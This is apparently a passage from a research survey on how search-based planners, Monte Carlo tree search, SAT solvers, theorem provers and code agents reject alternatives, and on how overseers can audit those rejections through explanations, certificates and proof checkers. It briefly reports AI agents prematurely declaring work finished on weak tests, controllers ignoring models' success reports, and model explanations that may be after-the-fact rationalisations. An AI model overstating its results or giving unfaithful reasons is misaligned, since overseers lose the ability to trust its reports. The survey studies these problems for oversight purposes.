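The kind of explanation an overseer needs depends on the decision. An overseer deciding whether to carry out today's plan mostly needs to know whether a better one exists, which an explanation of the problem shows directly. To decide whether to rely on the planner for the next year, the overseer needs to know how it discards routes. Re-planning could expose the faulty formula only if somebody happened to ask about the pass on a day when that route was shorter.

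Explanation-based learning does explain the search, because the contradiction stopped the branch and the rule prunes the next one. But like the other methods, it takes the model as given. If the model wrongly lists the pass as closed, a planner can correctly prove that no plan uses it, but the proof won't help a driver who could have crossed it.

### How Monte Carlo tree search neglects a move

The distinction matters more for Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs and in planning under uncertainty. It evaluates a move by simulating many futures. Each simulation follows moves already in the tree, adds a new position and estimates the outcome from there, often by playing random moves to the end. The search then uses the result to update the average outcome of every move along the path.

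To decide which move to simulate next, a common version of the algorithm picks the one with the highest value of

x̄ + c √(ln N / n),

where x̄ is the move's average result so far, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of simulations from that position, and c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has tried less often. Suppose N = 1,000 and c = 0.5, and the program has two moves to choose from:

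| Move | Times tried | Average result | Bonus for being little tried | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 900 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Y | 100 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

The next simulation goes to X. The search hasn't pruned Y, and Y's bonus will slowly grow as N increases. But if both averages stayed the same, Y would not get another simulation until the total reached about 27,000. A program that stops at 5,000 has in effect rejected Y, although no single step rejected it. The only recorded reason is a long series of comparisons that Y lost.

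An honest answer to "why not Y?" must therefore include the uncertainty. If every simulation ends in a win or a loss, Y won 45 out of 100 and X won 540 out of 900. If these were random samples, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.35 to 0.55 for Y and 0.57 to 0.63 for X, so Y is probably worse. However, the simulations are not random samples of good play. Y might be a sacrifice that loses after most continuations but wins after one precise sequence. Its average would stay low until the search found that sequence, and the search rarely tries Y. The answer should also say that the search tried Y one-ninth as often as X and never proved that Y loses.

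With fewer simulations, even "probably worse" would be an overstatement. If Y had won two out of five, its interval would run from about 0.12 to 0.77, which reveals almost nothing about how good Y was. An accurate explanation would be that the search didn't choose Y because it did badly in its first simulations and was given few more.

### Answering from the search tree

Baier and Kaisers (2020), in *Towards Explainable MCTS*, argue that an explanation of Monte Carlo tree search has to draw on the search itself. Two runs of the same program on the same problem can build different trees and choose different moves, so the rules of the game alone can't explain the choice.

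Explanation tools built for two board games, Connect Four and Breakthrough, include a "why not" command. The user suggests a move, and the command shows the most likely continuation after that move next to the one after the program's own choice. It then compares how often the simulations led to events that players care about, such as losing a particular piece. Another command lets the user explore the search tree down to positions that the program simulated only a few times.

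The wording of the answers depends on confidence intervals. A sample comparison describes some moves as "definitely worse", another as "probably worse" and another as possibly equal to the best. For a move that the planner explored little, Baier and Kaisers suggest saying that it looked less promising and got less thought, and ending with "My uncertainty is therefore higher here."

More advanced versions of the search record more than averages and counts. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) uses these records to generate explanations for a system that can play more than 1,400 games. One enhancement tracks the best and worst results still possible after each move. When the two are equal, the result is proven, so an explanation can separate moves that provably lose from moves that merely did badly in simulations. In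 a Connect Four example, the search proved that the chosen move wins and that one alternative loses.

Another enhancement scores a move by how well it does when it occurs later in a simulation as well as when it comes first. This gives the search some early information about moves it has hardly tried, and it can change which move the program plays. In a game of Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the program chose a move with an estimated 54.91% chance of winning, although 95 others had higher estimates, including one at 100%. According to the generated explanation, the program had not chosen by win probability, and the extra score had influenced the result.

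That explanation is unusually open about the selection rule, but it omits the number of simulations behind each estimate. The program ran 4,671 simulations that turn, 1,111 of them on the chosen move. If the rest were spread over the other 220 moves, each got about 16 on average, so the 100% estimate probably came from a handful of wins. Yet the explanation described 89 moves as "highly likely win" in a position it also described as balanced. A reader could easily conclude that the program had blundered. Including the simulation counts would prevent this.

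Kowalski and colleagues produce their text from templates. Other systems translate the user's question into a logical formula and check it against the tree, but experts have to rewrite part of the system for each new problem. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model instead. The planner saves its tree, and the model identifies which position and move the question is about. A separate step then checks whether the tree holds enough evidence. If it doesn't, the planner runs more simulations from that position. The model then writes an answer from the resulting statistics.

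The researchers tested this on 21 questions about FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent tries to cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. The language model identified the type of question correctly in 18 cases, but the move in only 15. The check for sufficient evidence, which used rules and human input, was correct in all 21. The final answers included evidence about risk in 19 cases, though an answer could contain the right evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion.

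One sample answer from the model, explaining why the agent went left, shows how this can happen. It correctly gave Left as the move with the highest average value, −0.733, compared with −0.761 for Right. But it also gave Right's high risk of 60.0% as a reason for rejecting it, when the risk for Left was 58.4%. Risk does affect the search, because falling into a hole lowers a move's average value, but such a small difference can't explain much. The answer also left out one of the possible moves. As Lu and colleagues point out, a user could not tell whether that move was unavailable, barely explored or ignored.

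Extra simulations create another difficulty because they run after the decision. Suppose a user asks about Y in the earlier example, and 800 more simulations raise its average from 0.45 to 0.62. Y now looks slightly better than X. This new evidence is useful because it suggests that the program chose badly, but it played no part in the choice. The program preferred X because Y had done poorly in its first 100 simulations. Reporting only the updated figures would hide that reason, so the system should keep the original statistics and show both.

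### What user studies have measured

An explanation can be accurate and still fail to help anyone. Some of the work on planner explanations includes tests with people, but they measured different things:

| Study | Participants | What they compared | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krarup and colleagues | 20 | Alternative plans with and without highlighted differences | Satisfaction | Median rating of 4 out of 5 with highlighting, 3 without |
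| Sreedharan and colleagues | 39 | A short reason or a list of three failed plans | Preference | About 95% preferred a short reason |
| Sreedharan and colleagues | 60 | Explanations with and without the unreachable subgoal | Preference | About 75% preferred to have the subgoal |
| Eifler | 100 in each of three planning domains | Planning with and without explanations of goal conflicts | Ability to identify trade-offs | Better with explanations |

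Eifler's study is the best evidence that explanations improve understanding, because it tested how well people identified trade-offs and included a group that received no explanations. The preference results are useful for designing explanations, but people may prefer a short reason because it is easier to read, whether or not they learn more from it.

The satisfaction study is weaker evidence than its statistics make it appear. Both groups could ask questions and see alternative plans, so it tested the value of highlighting differences and costs, not of having an explanation at all. The reported p-value, about one in ten million, is also consistent with a calculation that treats every questionnaire answer as independent, although each of the 20 people gave several. Some participants wanted more than a comparison. One expected a good explanation to show "the logic behind the reason" for a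 specific action, which is closer to an explanation of the search.

Overseers most need to know whether explanations help people notice a planner's mistakes. Participants in the satisfaction study thought the explanations could help them judge whether to trust the system, but the study could not test this because the plan they examined was already optimal. A better test could use plans like the crate-moving one, where asking a single well-chosen question would lead to a plan a third shorter. Researchers could mix these with optimal plans, let only some participants ask "why not?", and count how many bad plans each group accepted and how many good ones it rejected.

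## Can planners and theorem provers prove that a rejection was correct?

If a branch-and-bound planner has found a solution with a cost of 10, and can prove that every solution in some branch of its search tree has a cost of at least 12, those two numbers are enough to justify dropping the branch.

The 10 can easily be checked by adding up the costs in the solution. The 12 is harder to check because it is a claim about every solution in the branch. Planners usually get such a bound by solving an easier version of the problem. For example, a delivery planner can ignore the fuel limit and find the cheapest way to deliver the remaining parcels. Every route that respects the fuel limit is also allowed in the easier version, so if the cheapest route in that version brings the total to 12, no route that respects the limit can have a lower total.

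The argument is simple, but the program that carries it out may contain thousands of lines of optimised code, some of which may be wrong. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports that Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, wrongly labelled a solution as the best nine times, on four problems. A version of SCIP, another optimisation program, gave four wrong results even though it uses exact arithmetic to avoid rounding errors. The researchers found these errors because their own solver wrote a certificate that a separate program could check.

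### Proving that no plan exists

A plan is its own certificate, since anyone can follow its steps and see whether they reach the goal. To certify that no plan exists, a planner can supply a set of states that meets three conditions:

- The set contains the starting state.
- It contains no goal state.
- Every action that is possible in a state in the set leads to another state in the set.

No sequence of actions can ever leave such a set, so none can reach the goal.

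Suppose a robot in a corridor has to get into a locked storeroom, and the only key is inside the storeroom. The robot can put each of twenty boxes on any of ten shelves in the corridor, which gives 10²⁰ arrangements, too many for a planner to examine one by one. But no plan can leave the set of states in which the robot is in the corridor, the door is locked and the key is in the storeroom. Moving a box changes none of these three facts, unlocking the door requires the key, and picking up the key requires being in the storeroom. The starting state is in this set and no goal state is, so a short description of the set is enough to prove that no plan works.

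In *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, Wang and Abdulaziz (2025, revised 2026) point out that a certificate of unsolvability can, in the worst case, be exponentially longer than the problem, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

### Proving that no cheaper plan exists

Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, use a similar certificate for costs. The certificate is a set of pairs, each containing a state and the cost incurred to reach it. For the set to prove that no plan costs less than B, it must contain the starting state with cost zero and no goal state with a cost below B. It must also be closed, meaning that taking any action from a pair in the set, and adding that action's cost, leads to another pair in the set.

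For example, suppose a driver can reach the goal through X or through Y on one-way roads. The road to X costs 3 and the road from X to the goal costs 7, for a total of 10. The road to Y costs 4 and the road from Y to the goal costs 8, for a total of 12. The following set proves that no plan costs less than 10:

| Place | Amounts spent that the set includes |
|---|---|
| Start | 0 or more |
| X | 3 or more |
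| Y | 2 or more |
| Goal | 10 or more |

Anyone can check the four roads one at a time. For instance, if a driver has spent at least 2 by the time they leave Y and pays another 8 to reach the goal, the total is at least 10. The entry for Y contains the reason for rejecting that route. A route through Y could cost less than 10 only if reaching Y cost less than 2, but it costs 4.

Dold and colleagues show how A*, a standard search algorithm, can write such a certificate as it runs. A* uses a heuristic, a function that estimates the remaining cost from a state, and always explores the state with the lowest total of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. The algorithm records each state it explores, along with the cost of reaching it. For each state it leaves unexplored, the heuristic has to supply a proof that any plan through that state would cost at least B. The value of B isn't available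 until A* finds a plan, so the algorithm writes placeholders in the log and defines them at the end.

The log consists of pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities whose variables can only be 0 or 1. A program called VeriPB checks that each new inequality follows from earlier ones by a few simple rules. Suppose x, y and z stand for three switches, and at least one switch in every pair is on:

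x + y ≥ 1, y + z ≥ 1, x + z ≥ 1

Adding these gives 2x + 2y + 2z ≥ 3. Dividing by 2 gives x + y + z ≥ 1.5, and since the left side is a whole number, it must be at least 2. The checker needs only this kind of arithmetic and no information about A* or the heuristic. A bug in the planner may therefore produce a certificate that the checker rejects, but it can't make a correct checker accept a false bound. *Lower Bound Certificates Planning* is a computer-checked proof, written mostly by AI models, that the certificates are sound.

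### What proof logging costs

Dold and colleagues prove that logging slows A* down by no more than a constant factor for the heuristics they studied, but the constant could be 1.1 or 50. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) measured the slowdown from VeriPB logging in a different solver, which tries to satisfy as many constraints as possible. The median slowdown was 19%, but a tenth of the problems took more than 4.61 times as long. The solver failed with logging on six of the 701 problems it could solve without it.

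Checking a proof can take longer than solving the problem. In *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach*, proof logging added a median of 10.7% to the running time, but checking took a median of 5.9 times as long as solving. The solver finished 741 problems with logging turned on, and VeriPB could check 712 of the proofs within ten hours each, which would leave an overseer with 29 unchecked proofs.

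A planner can avoid logging every search if someone proves in advance that its heuristic is safe. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write heuristics for thirteen types of planning problem. For each heuristic h, the model also had to write a proof in Lean that h never overestimates the remaining cost. It is enough to prove two facts:

h(s) = 0 for every goal state s

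h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′) for every action a that leads from s to s′ at cost c(a)

Along any plan, the estimate can fall by no more than the plan's cost, and it must reach zero at the goal. The estimate at the start therefore can't be higher than that cost.

One of the thirteen types involves a lift that takes passengers to their floors. The model's heuristic is 2W + R + F, where W is the number of passengers waiting, R is the number riding, and F is the number of other floors where the lift still has to stop. Each waiting passenger has to get on and get off, each riding passenger has to get off, and each new floor takes at least one move. With three people waiting, one riding and four other floors to visit, at least 11 actions remain. A planner that already has a plan of 20 actions can drop any branch that took 10 actions to reach this point.

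The overseer doesn't have to trust the language model, because Lean checks the proof. An automatic controller also ignores the model's report of success, rebuilds everything, and rejects any proof that contains a placeholder or a new assumption. Even with these checks, the planner solved 281 of 900 competition problems, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading planner without such guarantees, and 67 of 270 problems of new types, compared with 51. However, the proofs show only that the plans it returns are optimal. They don't cover cases where it classifies a state as a dead end or a problem as unsolvable.

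### Actions that overlap in time

Certificates are harder to produce when actions take time and can overlap. In an example from Wang and Abdulaziz, someone has to mend fuses in a dark cellar by the light of matches, with only one hand free. If each match burns long enough to mend two fuses, the job is impossible whenever there are more than twice as many fuses as matches. A person can see this at once, but a planner that doesn't find the counting argument has to consider a huge number of ways to time the actions.

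Wang and Abdulaziz translated the planning problem into a network of timed automata, which are simple machines with clocks, instead of changing a planner to make it write certificates. They did this because a program already exists that can certify what such a network can't do. A mistake in the translation could turn a solvable problem into an impossible one, and the certificate would then be correct for the wrong problem. They therefore proved in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean, that if the planning problem has a plan, the network has a run that matches it. If the certificate shows that no such run exists, there is no plan. The code and proofs come to about 43,000 lines.

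The verified system certified 75 of 397 impossible problems. For the other 322, the only accurate result it could give was "unknown", because it ran out of time (176), ran out of memory (135) or gave no verdict (11). Five unverified methods solved between 2 and 146 of the 397 problems, so the verified system was competitive with some of them.

### How SAT solvers learn from contradictions

A SAT solver looks for a way to make a list of clauses true. Each clause consists of variables, or their negations, joined by "or". Suppose the list includes these two:

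- not a, or b
- not a, or not b

The solver guesses that a is true. The clause "not a, or b" then forces b to be true, while "not a, or not b" forces b to be false. This is a contradiction, so a must be false, and the solver adds "not a" to its list of clauses. If the problem has 100 variables, the new clause lets the solver skip half of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, or about 6 × 10²⁹.

Most contradictions depend on several guesses. The solver works backwards through the values it was forced to set, finds a small group of guesses that led to the contradiction, and learns a clause that forbids that combination. If it had guessed fifty other variables before guessing that a was true, it would still learn just "not a", because those guesses played no part in the contradiction. The learned clause is a faithful reason because the solver prunes with it, as the planner does with its rule about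 rolling a metal blank.

### Checking that no solution exists

When a solver concludes that no assignment works, it can write out the clauses it learned, in order, as a proof. The best-known format is DRAT, and SAT competitions require solvers to supply proofs of this kind. Suppose the list above has two more clauses, "a, or c" and "a, or not c". The whole proof then has two lines:

1. not a
2. the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy

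The checker tests each line by assuming that it is false and following the forced values. If "not a" is false, a is true, which leads to the contradiction over b, so the checker accepts the line and adds it to the list. The empty clause requires no assumption, but the line just added forces a to be false, so "a, or c" forces c to be true and "a, or not c" forces it to be false. The four original clauses therefore can't all hold. The checker never tries alternative values, so it doesn't repeat the solver's search.

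DRAT also lets a solver add a clause that doesn't follow from the list, as long as the checker can confirm that the clause won't eliminate every remaining solution. For example, if two trucks are identical, a solver may be able to assume that truck 1 takes the first parcel. This is safe for proving that no solution exists, but it may remove a solution that somebody would have preferred.

Solvers also delete clauses to save memory, and they don't have to justify this when they claim that no solution exists. Deleting a clause only removes a restriction, so any assignment that satisfied the longer list of clauses also satisfies the shorter one. If the shorter list is contradictory, the longer one must have been too. A bad deletion may remove a clause that the proof needs later, and the checker will then reject the proof, but it can't make a false proof pass. If the solver instead claims to have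 found a solution, somebody has to check the assignment against the original list, because it may violate a deleted clause.

Proofs can be very large. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to show that every way of colouring the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red or blue includes three numbers of the same colour with a² + b² = c². The DRAT proof took up about 200 terabytes.

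Most proofs are far smaller. Pandey (2026), in *The Refutation Gap*, looked for the smallest circuits that carry out certain calculations used in encryption. To prove that a circuit with m gates is the smallest, a solver has to show that none with m − 1 gates exists. Pandey had 121 such results, originally supported only by the solver's answer. A separate checker verified proofs for 111 of them, and a simple counting argument proved the other ten. The median proof was 1.1 megabytes, and checking took 1.9 times as long as solving. The largest was 301 megabytes and took 440 seconds to check.

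None of the 121 values turned out to be wrong. Certification was still worthwhile, because nobody could have known this beforehand, and the errors in Gurobi and SCIP show that solvers can produce false results. Pandey also found that researchers in this field rarely try to prove that a circuit is the smallest possible. For one calculation in the AES cipher, they have published nine gate counts since 2001, reducing the best known circuit from 108 gates to 88. The only known lower limit, which comes from simple counting, is 32, so the smallest possible circuit could have anywhere from 32 to 88 gates.

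Unlike an ordinary search log, a certificate can also show that it is complete. *Automated Lower Bounds for Bilinear Complexity over Finite Fields* (2026) describes a search that proves how many multiplications certain calculations need. Its verifier works out the cases independently and follows the same branches as the search, so it rejects any record that skips a case.

### Redundant formulas

Some theorem provers work a little like SAT solvers, but in a richer language that can express claims about all numbers or all sets. A saturation prover, such as Vampire or E, adds the negation of the conjecture to the axioms and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. It may generate millions of formulas, so it has to discard many of them.

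A theorem prover can safely discard a formula that is redundant, meaning roughly that it follows from simpler formulas the prover keeps. If the prover already has "every number on the list is even", it doesn't need "the third number on the list is even, or the list is short". If it has the equation x + 0 = x, it can replace f(a + 0) = b with f(a) = b. A fixed ordering determines which formulas count as simpler, so the prover can't discard both formulas in a pair just because each follows from the other. These rules preserve completeness, meaning that if the axioms and the negated conjecture contradict each other, a prover that eventually processes every formula it keeps will find a contradiction.

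So if such a prover runs out of formulas without finding a contradiction, the conjecture doesn't follow from the axioms. Provers often can't reach this result, because there may always be more formulas to derive. They may also discard formulas because they are long, or because there probably won't be time to use them. A prover that has done this can run out of formulas even when the conjecture does follow. Any proof it finds is still valid, because the validity of each step doesn't depend on the discarded formulas. As with deleted clauses, an unjustified discard matters only if the system then claims that no proof exists.

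### Low scores in neural provers

Neural provers use a trained network to decide where to search. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that looks for proofs in Lean. At each point in a proof, Lean keeps a list of what is left to prove. The network scores the current state and suggests tactics, which are small programs that carry out a step of the proof. A tree search then spends most of its time on the states with the best scores.

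A state with a poor score may still be provable. AlphaProof's training gives it a reward of −1 for each tactic, so the score estimates how much work is left. A true statement with a long proof may score as badly as a false one. The search will then neglect it, just as Monte Carlo tree search can neglect a good move that did badly in its first simulations.

Provers sometimes have a much better reason to reject a proof state. Suppose a prover is trying to prove that n² ≥ n for every positive whole number n, and one of its steps replaces this with the stronger claim that n² > n. The new claim is false for n = 1, so no further steps can prove it, and the prover can drop the whole branch. Unlike the counterexample to sorting program A, this counterexample also rules out everything the prover could have built from the rejected state.

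AlphaProof does look for disproofs, but of whole statements. For its training, another model translated about 1 million problems into some 80 million formal statements, many of which didn't match the original problem. The system randomly assigned its search processes to prove or disprove each statement. A disproof is a proof of the statement's negation, so Lean can check it like any other proof. Attempts that found neither a proof nor a disproof timed out, and some statements were still undecided when training ended. The network improved by learning from the proofs and disproofs.

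Other systems use failures more directly. The coding agent in LeanPlan reads Lean's feedback on a failed proof and revises the proof. This feedback is a reliable reason to reject that version of the proof, but the statement it was meant to prove may still be true.

AlphaProof's results show that a failed search can be weak evidence that no proof exists. Increasing the search from two minutes to twelve hours on one Google AI chip raised the share of problems it solved by more than 10 percentage points, on both Mathematical Olympiad and university competition problems. Training it further on variations of each hard problem added another 15 points. On both sets, therefore, more than a quarter of the problems had a proof that the two-minute search didn't find.

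### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct.

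They applied four tests, which Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had set out nine days earlier:

- **Is the formal statement right?** Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and experts had examined it carefully.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
- **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof was exactly the one in Mathlib.
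- **Is the proof valid?** Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Using several checkers matters because Lean itself has had a bug that could have let it accept a false proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem if set theory is consistent. All the checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 separate files that compiled without errors and records that one independent checker accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes.

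None of these tests used the ideas that Alpöge and Claude tried and abandoned. A complete record of those ideas might help historians, or mathematicians working on related problems, but it would not make the theorem more certain.

The failures before the proof did not settle the question either. By early November 2026, mathematicians had tried for 167 years to prove the hypothesis without success, even though it was true. An AI system that reports "no proof found" after a few hours of searching gives much weaker evidence than those failures did, unless it also supplies a disproof or shows that its search covered every possibility.

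### Proving the wrong thing

A certificate applies only to the formal problem given to the system. For example, *RPX* (2026) describes a way to certify that two versions of an optimisation problem are related as an AI agent claims. The certificate can still be valid if both versions leave out a constraint from the customer's written request, so someone has to compare the formal version with the request separately.

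The same problem affected OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers. Xena counted 290 results with Lean code and found that the code for about 38 of them didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw that Lean had accepted a paper's code could easily have assumed that it did.

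Pandey ran into this problem while building the circuits. The program that set up the calculations for one cipher, CLEFIA, arranged the numbers in the wrong pattern. Every check inside the system could have passed, because the circuits did carry out the calculation the program specified. Pandey noticed the mistake because one circuit had 134 gates and the published figure was 121. In another case, Pandey reversed the way a cipher used its matrix because of a confident argument in a review of the source material, but a numerical test then showed that the original version had been right.

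Some systems can catch part of this automatically. LeanPlan's proofs rely on assumptions about the problem, such as that two objects can't be in the same place, and the planner checks these before it starts. In one competition problem, the check failed because the file listed a tile as empty when a robot was standing on it, which would have allowed a second robot to move there. The organisers have since corrected the file. However, such checks find only violations of assumptions that somebody wrote down.

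An overseer with limited time should therefore read the formal statement, which is often short, and leave the proof to the checker, since reading the proof is rarely an option. The Lean and Mathlib communities were still looking forward to mathematicians explaining the new ideas in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis after they had certified it.

A readable explanation matters most when someone wants to change the problem. The taxi customer who learned about the new regulation could ask for an exemption. If a checker had only confirmed that one taxi wasn't enough, she would still have to find out why.

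## How do code agents and program-evolution systems reject candidates?

Systems that write programs run each candidate, score it and work mostly on the high scorers. They can rarely prove that a rejected candidate was worse than the one they return. They also generate a lot of text, including critiques, debates and descriptions of edits. Some of this text affects which candidates survive, but much of it is logged with the decision without affecting it.

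### How programs evolve

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to improve programs over many generations. Similar open-source systems include OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into four steps. First, the system picks one or more parents from a population of programs, usually at random but favoring those with higher scores. A language model then edits one parent or combines several. Next, a user-supplied evaluator runs the new program and scores it. Finally, the system adds the program to the population and starts again.

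| Step | What the log can hold | What determines the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Choose parents | The parents and their scores | A random draw that favours high scores |
| Edit | The prompt, the new code, the model's reasoning and a short description of the edit | The language model |
| Evaluate | Scores, error messages and running times | The user's scoring code |
| Keep or drop | The program's place in the population | A rule based on scores, and sometimes on similarity |

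Suppose the system starts from sorting program B, which swaps neighbours until none is out of order. The model adds a check and describes the edit as "stop early if a pass makes no swaps". That description explains why the model made the change, but not why the system later neglected the new program, because the model wrote the description before the evaluator ran. If the new program still takes more than two seconds on a long random list, the reason is its running time. A run of this kind may contain a hundred explanations of edits but no written explanation of why any candidate failed.

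GEPA, another open-source system, guides its edits with plain-language lessons from earlier attempts. A lesson such as "avoid nested loops" could stop the model from writing programs with nested loops at all, which would prune them without leaving any rejected candidates in the log.

### Rejection by neglect

Most of these systems don't mark programs as rejected. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, collected 10,672 programs from runs of OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX. GEPA explicitly rejected 1,708 of its 2,137 programs. The other three have no rejected programs in the data. They drop a program by not choosing it as a parent, much as Monte Carlo tree search can rarely explore a move without ruling it out.

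This kind of rejection is partly random because the choice of parents is partly random. If a program has a 0.5% chance of becoming a parent in each of 100 rounds, the chance that the system never picks it is 61%. With a 2% chance per round, this falls to 13%. The program's score explains why its odds were low, but a full account of why it had no descendants would also include the odds and the random draws.

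Whether a candidate is rejected can also depend on the other programs in the population. OpenEvolve uses an archive modelled on MAP-Elites, a method that sorts candidates into categories and keeps the best in each. A slow program can survive if it is the best of the short ones, while a faster program in another category is discarded because that category has a better one. To understand the rejection, an overseer needs to know the program's category and which program beat it.

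ShinkaEvolve also rejects programs for lack of novelty. It compares programs across the population by turning each one's code into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar code close together. This keeps the search from wasting compute on near-copies, but code that looks almost the same can behave very differently. For example, if a sorting program loses duplicates and a one-line change fixes it, a rule based on code similarity could reject the fixed program for being too close to the broken one.

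The AI Scientist v2 has a language model choose the best experiment in its search tree. An overseer can't recalculate that choice, but can change the inputs to test what influences it, as Luo and colleagues did when they reversed the test scores.

### Scores and explanations in SWE-Search

Software agents that fix bugs often work on code whose tests cover only part of the problem, so some use a model to evaluate unfinished work. *SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024) added Monte Carlo tree search, which passes rewards up a tree, to an agent called Moatless Tools. One model, the action agent, searches the code, plans, edits and runs tests. Another, the value agent, reads everything done so far on a branch of the tree and produces a score and a written explanation.

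A formula then picks the next branch to extend. Its basic form is

V(s, a) + C √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)) + α e^(−β(d − 1)) − γ √d,

where V(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s, N counts visits, d is the depth in the tree, and C, α, β and γ are constants. The first two terms work as in ordinary Monte Carlo tree search. The other two encourage exploration near the start and discourage very long branches. A separate rule abandons a branch after several low scores in a row.

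Antoniades and colleagues kept language models out of this step, partly to make it easier to interpret. However, its arithmetic starts from a language model's score, which an overseer can't recalculate.

The value agent is prompted to write its explanation before the score, so the explanation is a decision-time reason and could influence the score. The paper doesn't test whether it does, so the explanation may be a rationalisation.

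The explanation has a clearer effect on the next attempt, because the action agent receives it when the search returns to an earlier point and tries again. In one example, from the mathematics library SymPy, the action agent edited the code, saw its tests pass and declared the job finished. The value agent pointed out that the tests might have missed some cases and gave a low score. On the next attempt, the action agent wrote new tests, which failed, and then made further edits that fixed the bug. The criticism was useful whether or not it determined the score, because it led to failing tests that anyone could run.

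The explanations can also be wrong. Early versions of the value agent often misunderstood the purpose of an action. In one case, the value agent gave a low score because it did not recognise that the action agent had found the right file. The score alone would have made the branch look weak, but an overseer who read the explanation could have noticed the mistake. Separate instructions for judging searches, plans and edits reduced such errors.

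On 300 real bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark, the system raised the share that GPT-4o fixed from 25.7% to 31.0%, and the average relative improvement across five models was 23%. The search also used far more computing, which raised GPT-4o's bill from about $41 to $576. When Antoniades and colleagues gave the plain agent five separate attempts, much of the advantage disappeared for some models. With Llama 3.1, at least one of five answers was correct for 22.3% of bugs with the search and 21.7% without it, compared with 22.3% and 17.0% for GPT-4o-mini. These comparisons measure the whole system, so they can't separate the effect of the written explanations from that of the scores or the search.

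### Choosing a branch and choosing an answer

In his study of 13 coding agents, Rombaut distinguishes between choosing which branch to extend during a tree search and choosing which finished solution to return afterwards. A system can use different methods for the two choices, so a reason recorded for one may not explain the other.

SWE-Search uses its formula for branches and a debate for the final choice. Five model agents argue over three rounds about which of up to five finished patches is best, and a final model call picks one based on their answers. When at least one patch fixed the bug, the value agent's scores identified a correct patch 73% of the time on average, and the debate did so 84% of the time. With GPT-4o-mini, however, the debate did worse than the scores.

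At 84% accuracy, the debate rejected a working patch and returned a broken one in about one case in six. The accuracy figure also doesn't show that the arguments caused the improvement. Comparing the patches side by side or asking five agents instead of one may have helped. The final explanation would not help an overseer distinguish these possibilities, because the prompt tells the model to give its conclusion without referring to individual participants. An overseer has to read the earlier rounds to find out whether the agents agreed.

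DARS-Agent uses its critic only during the search, and a separately trained reviewer judges the finished patches. Rombaut notes that the critic shares the proposer's biases because both use the same model. Prometheus asks a model up to ten times which finished patch is best and stops once no other patch can get more votes than the leader. Six of the 13 agents, including OpenHands and Codex CLI, keep revising one attempt instead of building a set of alternatives, so their rejected candidates are earlier versions of the same code.

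An agent's final choice among finished patches is easier to audit than its decision to drop a branch early. If the agent rejects four patches, an overseer can run new tests on all four and see whether any was better than the one it returned. But a branch dropped after two steps has no finished patches to test, so the overseer would have to continue the search from there to find out what it would have produced.

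The records also differ in how much they preserve. DARS-Agent stores the alternatives at each branch point along with the critic's responses, and Moatless Tools stores rewards, visit counts and a snapshot of the files. OpenHands keeps a list of events that can't be changed, even when it shortens what the model sees. Aider replaces older messages with a summary, so the record may contain only a paraphrase of the model's original reason for abandoning an approach.

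### Does criticism help beyond the test results?

If a program passes six of ten tests, a critic might usefully explain what is wrong with it. But writing and reading criticism costs money, and the failed tests may already contain most of the useful information.

*Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) introduces DREAM, a method that builds on an earlier tree search called CodeTree for programming tasks. CodeTree rates each program by combining the percentage of tests it passes with a score from a language-model critic. The paper reports that the critic brought only marginal benefit, so DREAM rates programs by the tests alone.

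This result doesn't rule out a benefit from written criticism in a large codebase, because it concerns the critic's score and DREAM's programming benchmarks are mostly short exercises with visible tests. In the SymPy example, every test the agent ran had passed, so the test results gave it no reason to continue. A critic probably helps most when the tests are weak, which is also when its judgments are hardest to check.

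A direct test of the written feedback would run the same search with and without it, keeping the scores and the number of attempts the same. SWE-Search has a setting that turns the feedback off, but the paper reports no success rates with it off. Antoniades and colleagues say that without feedback, the agent often took very similar actions when it returned to an earlier point. This suggests that the feedback adds variety, though any text that differed between attempts might have done the same.

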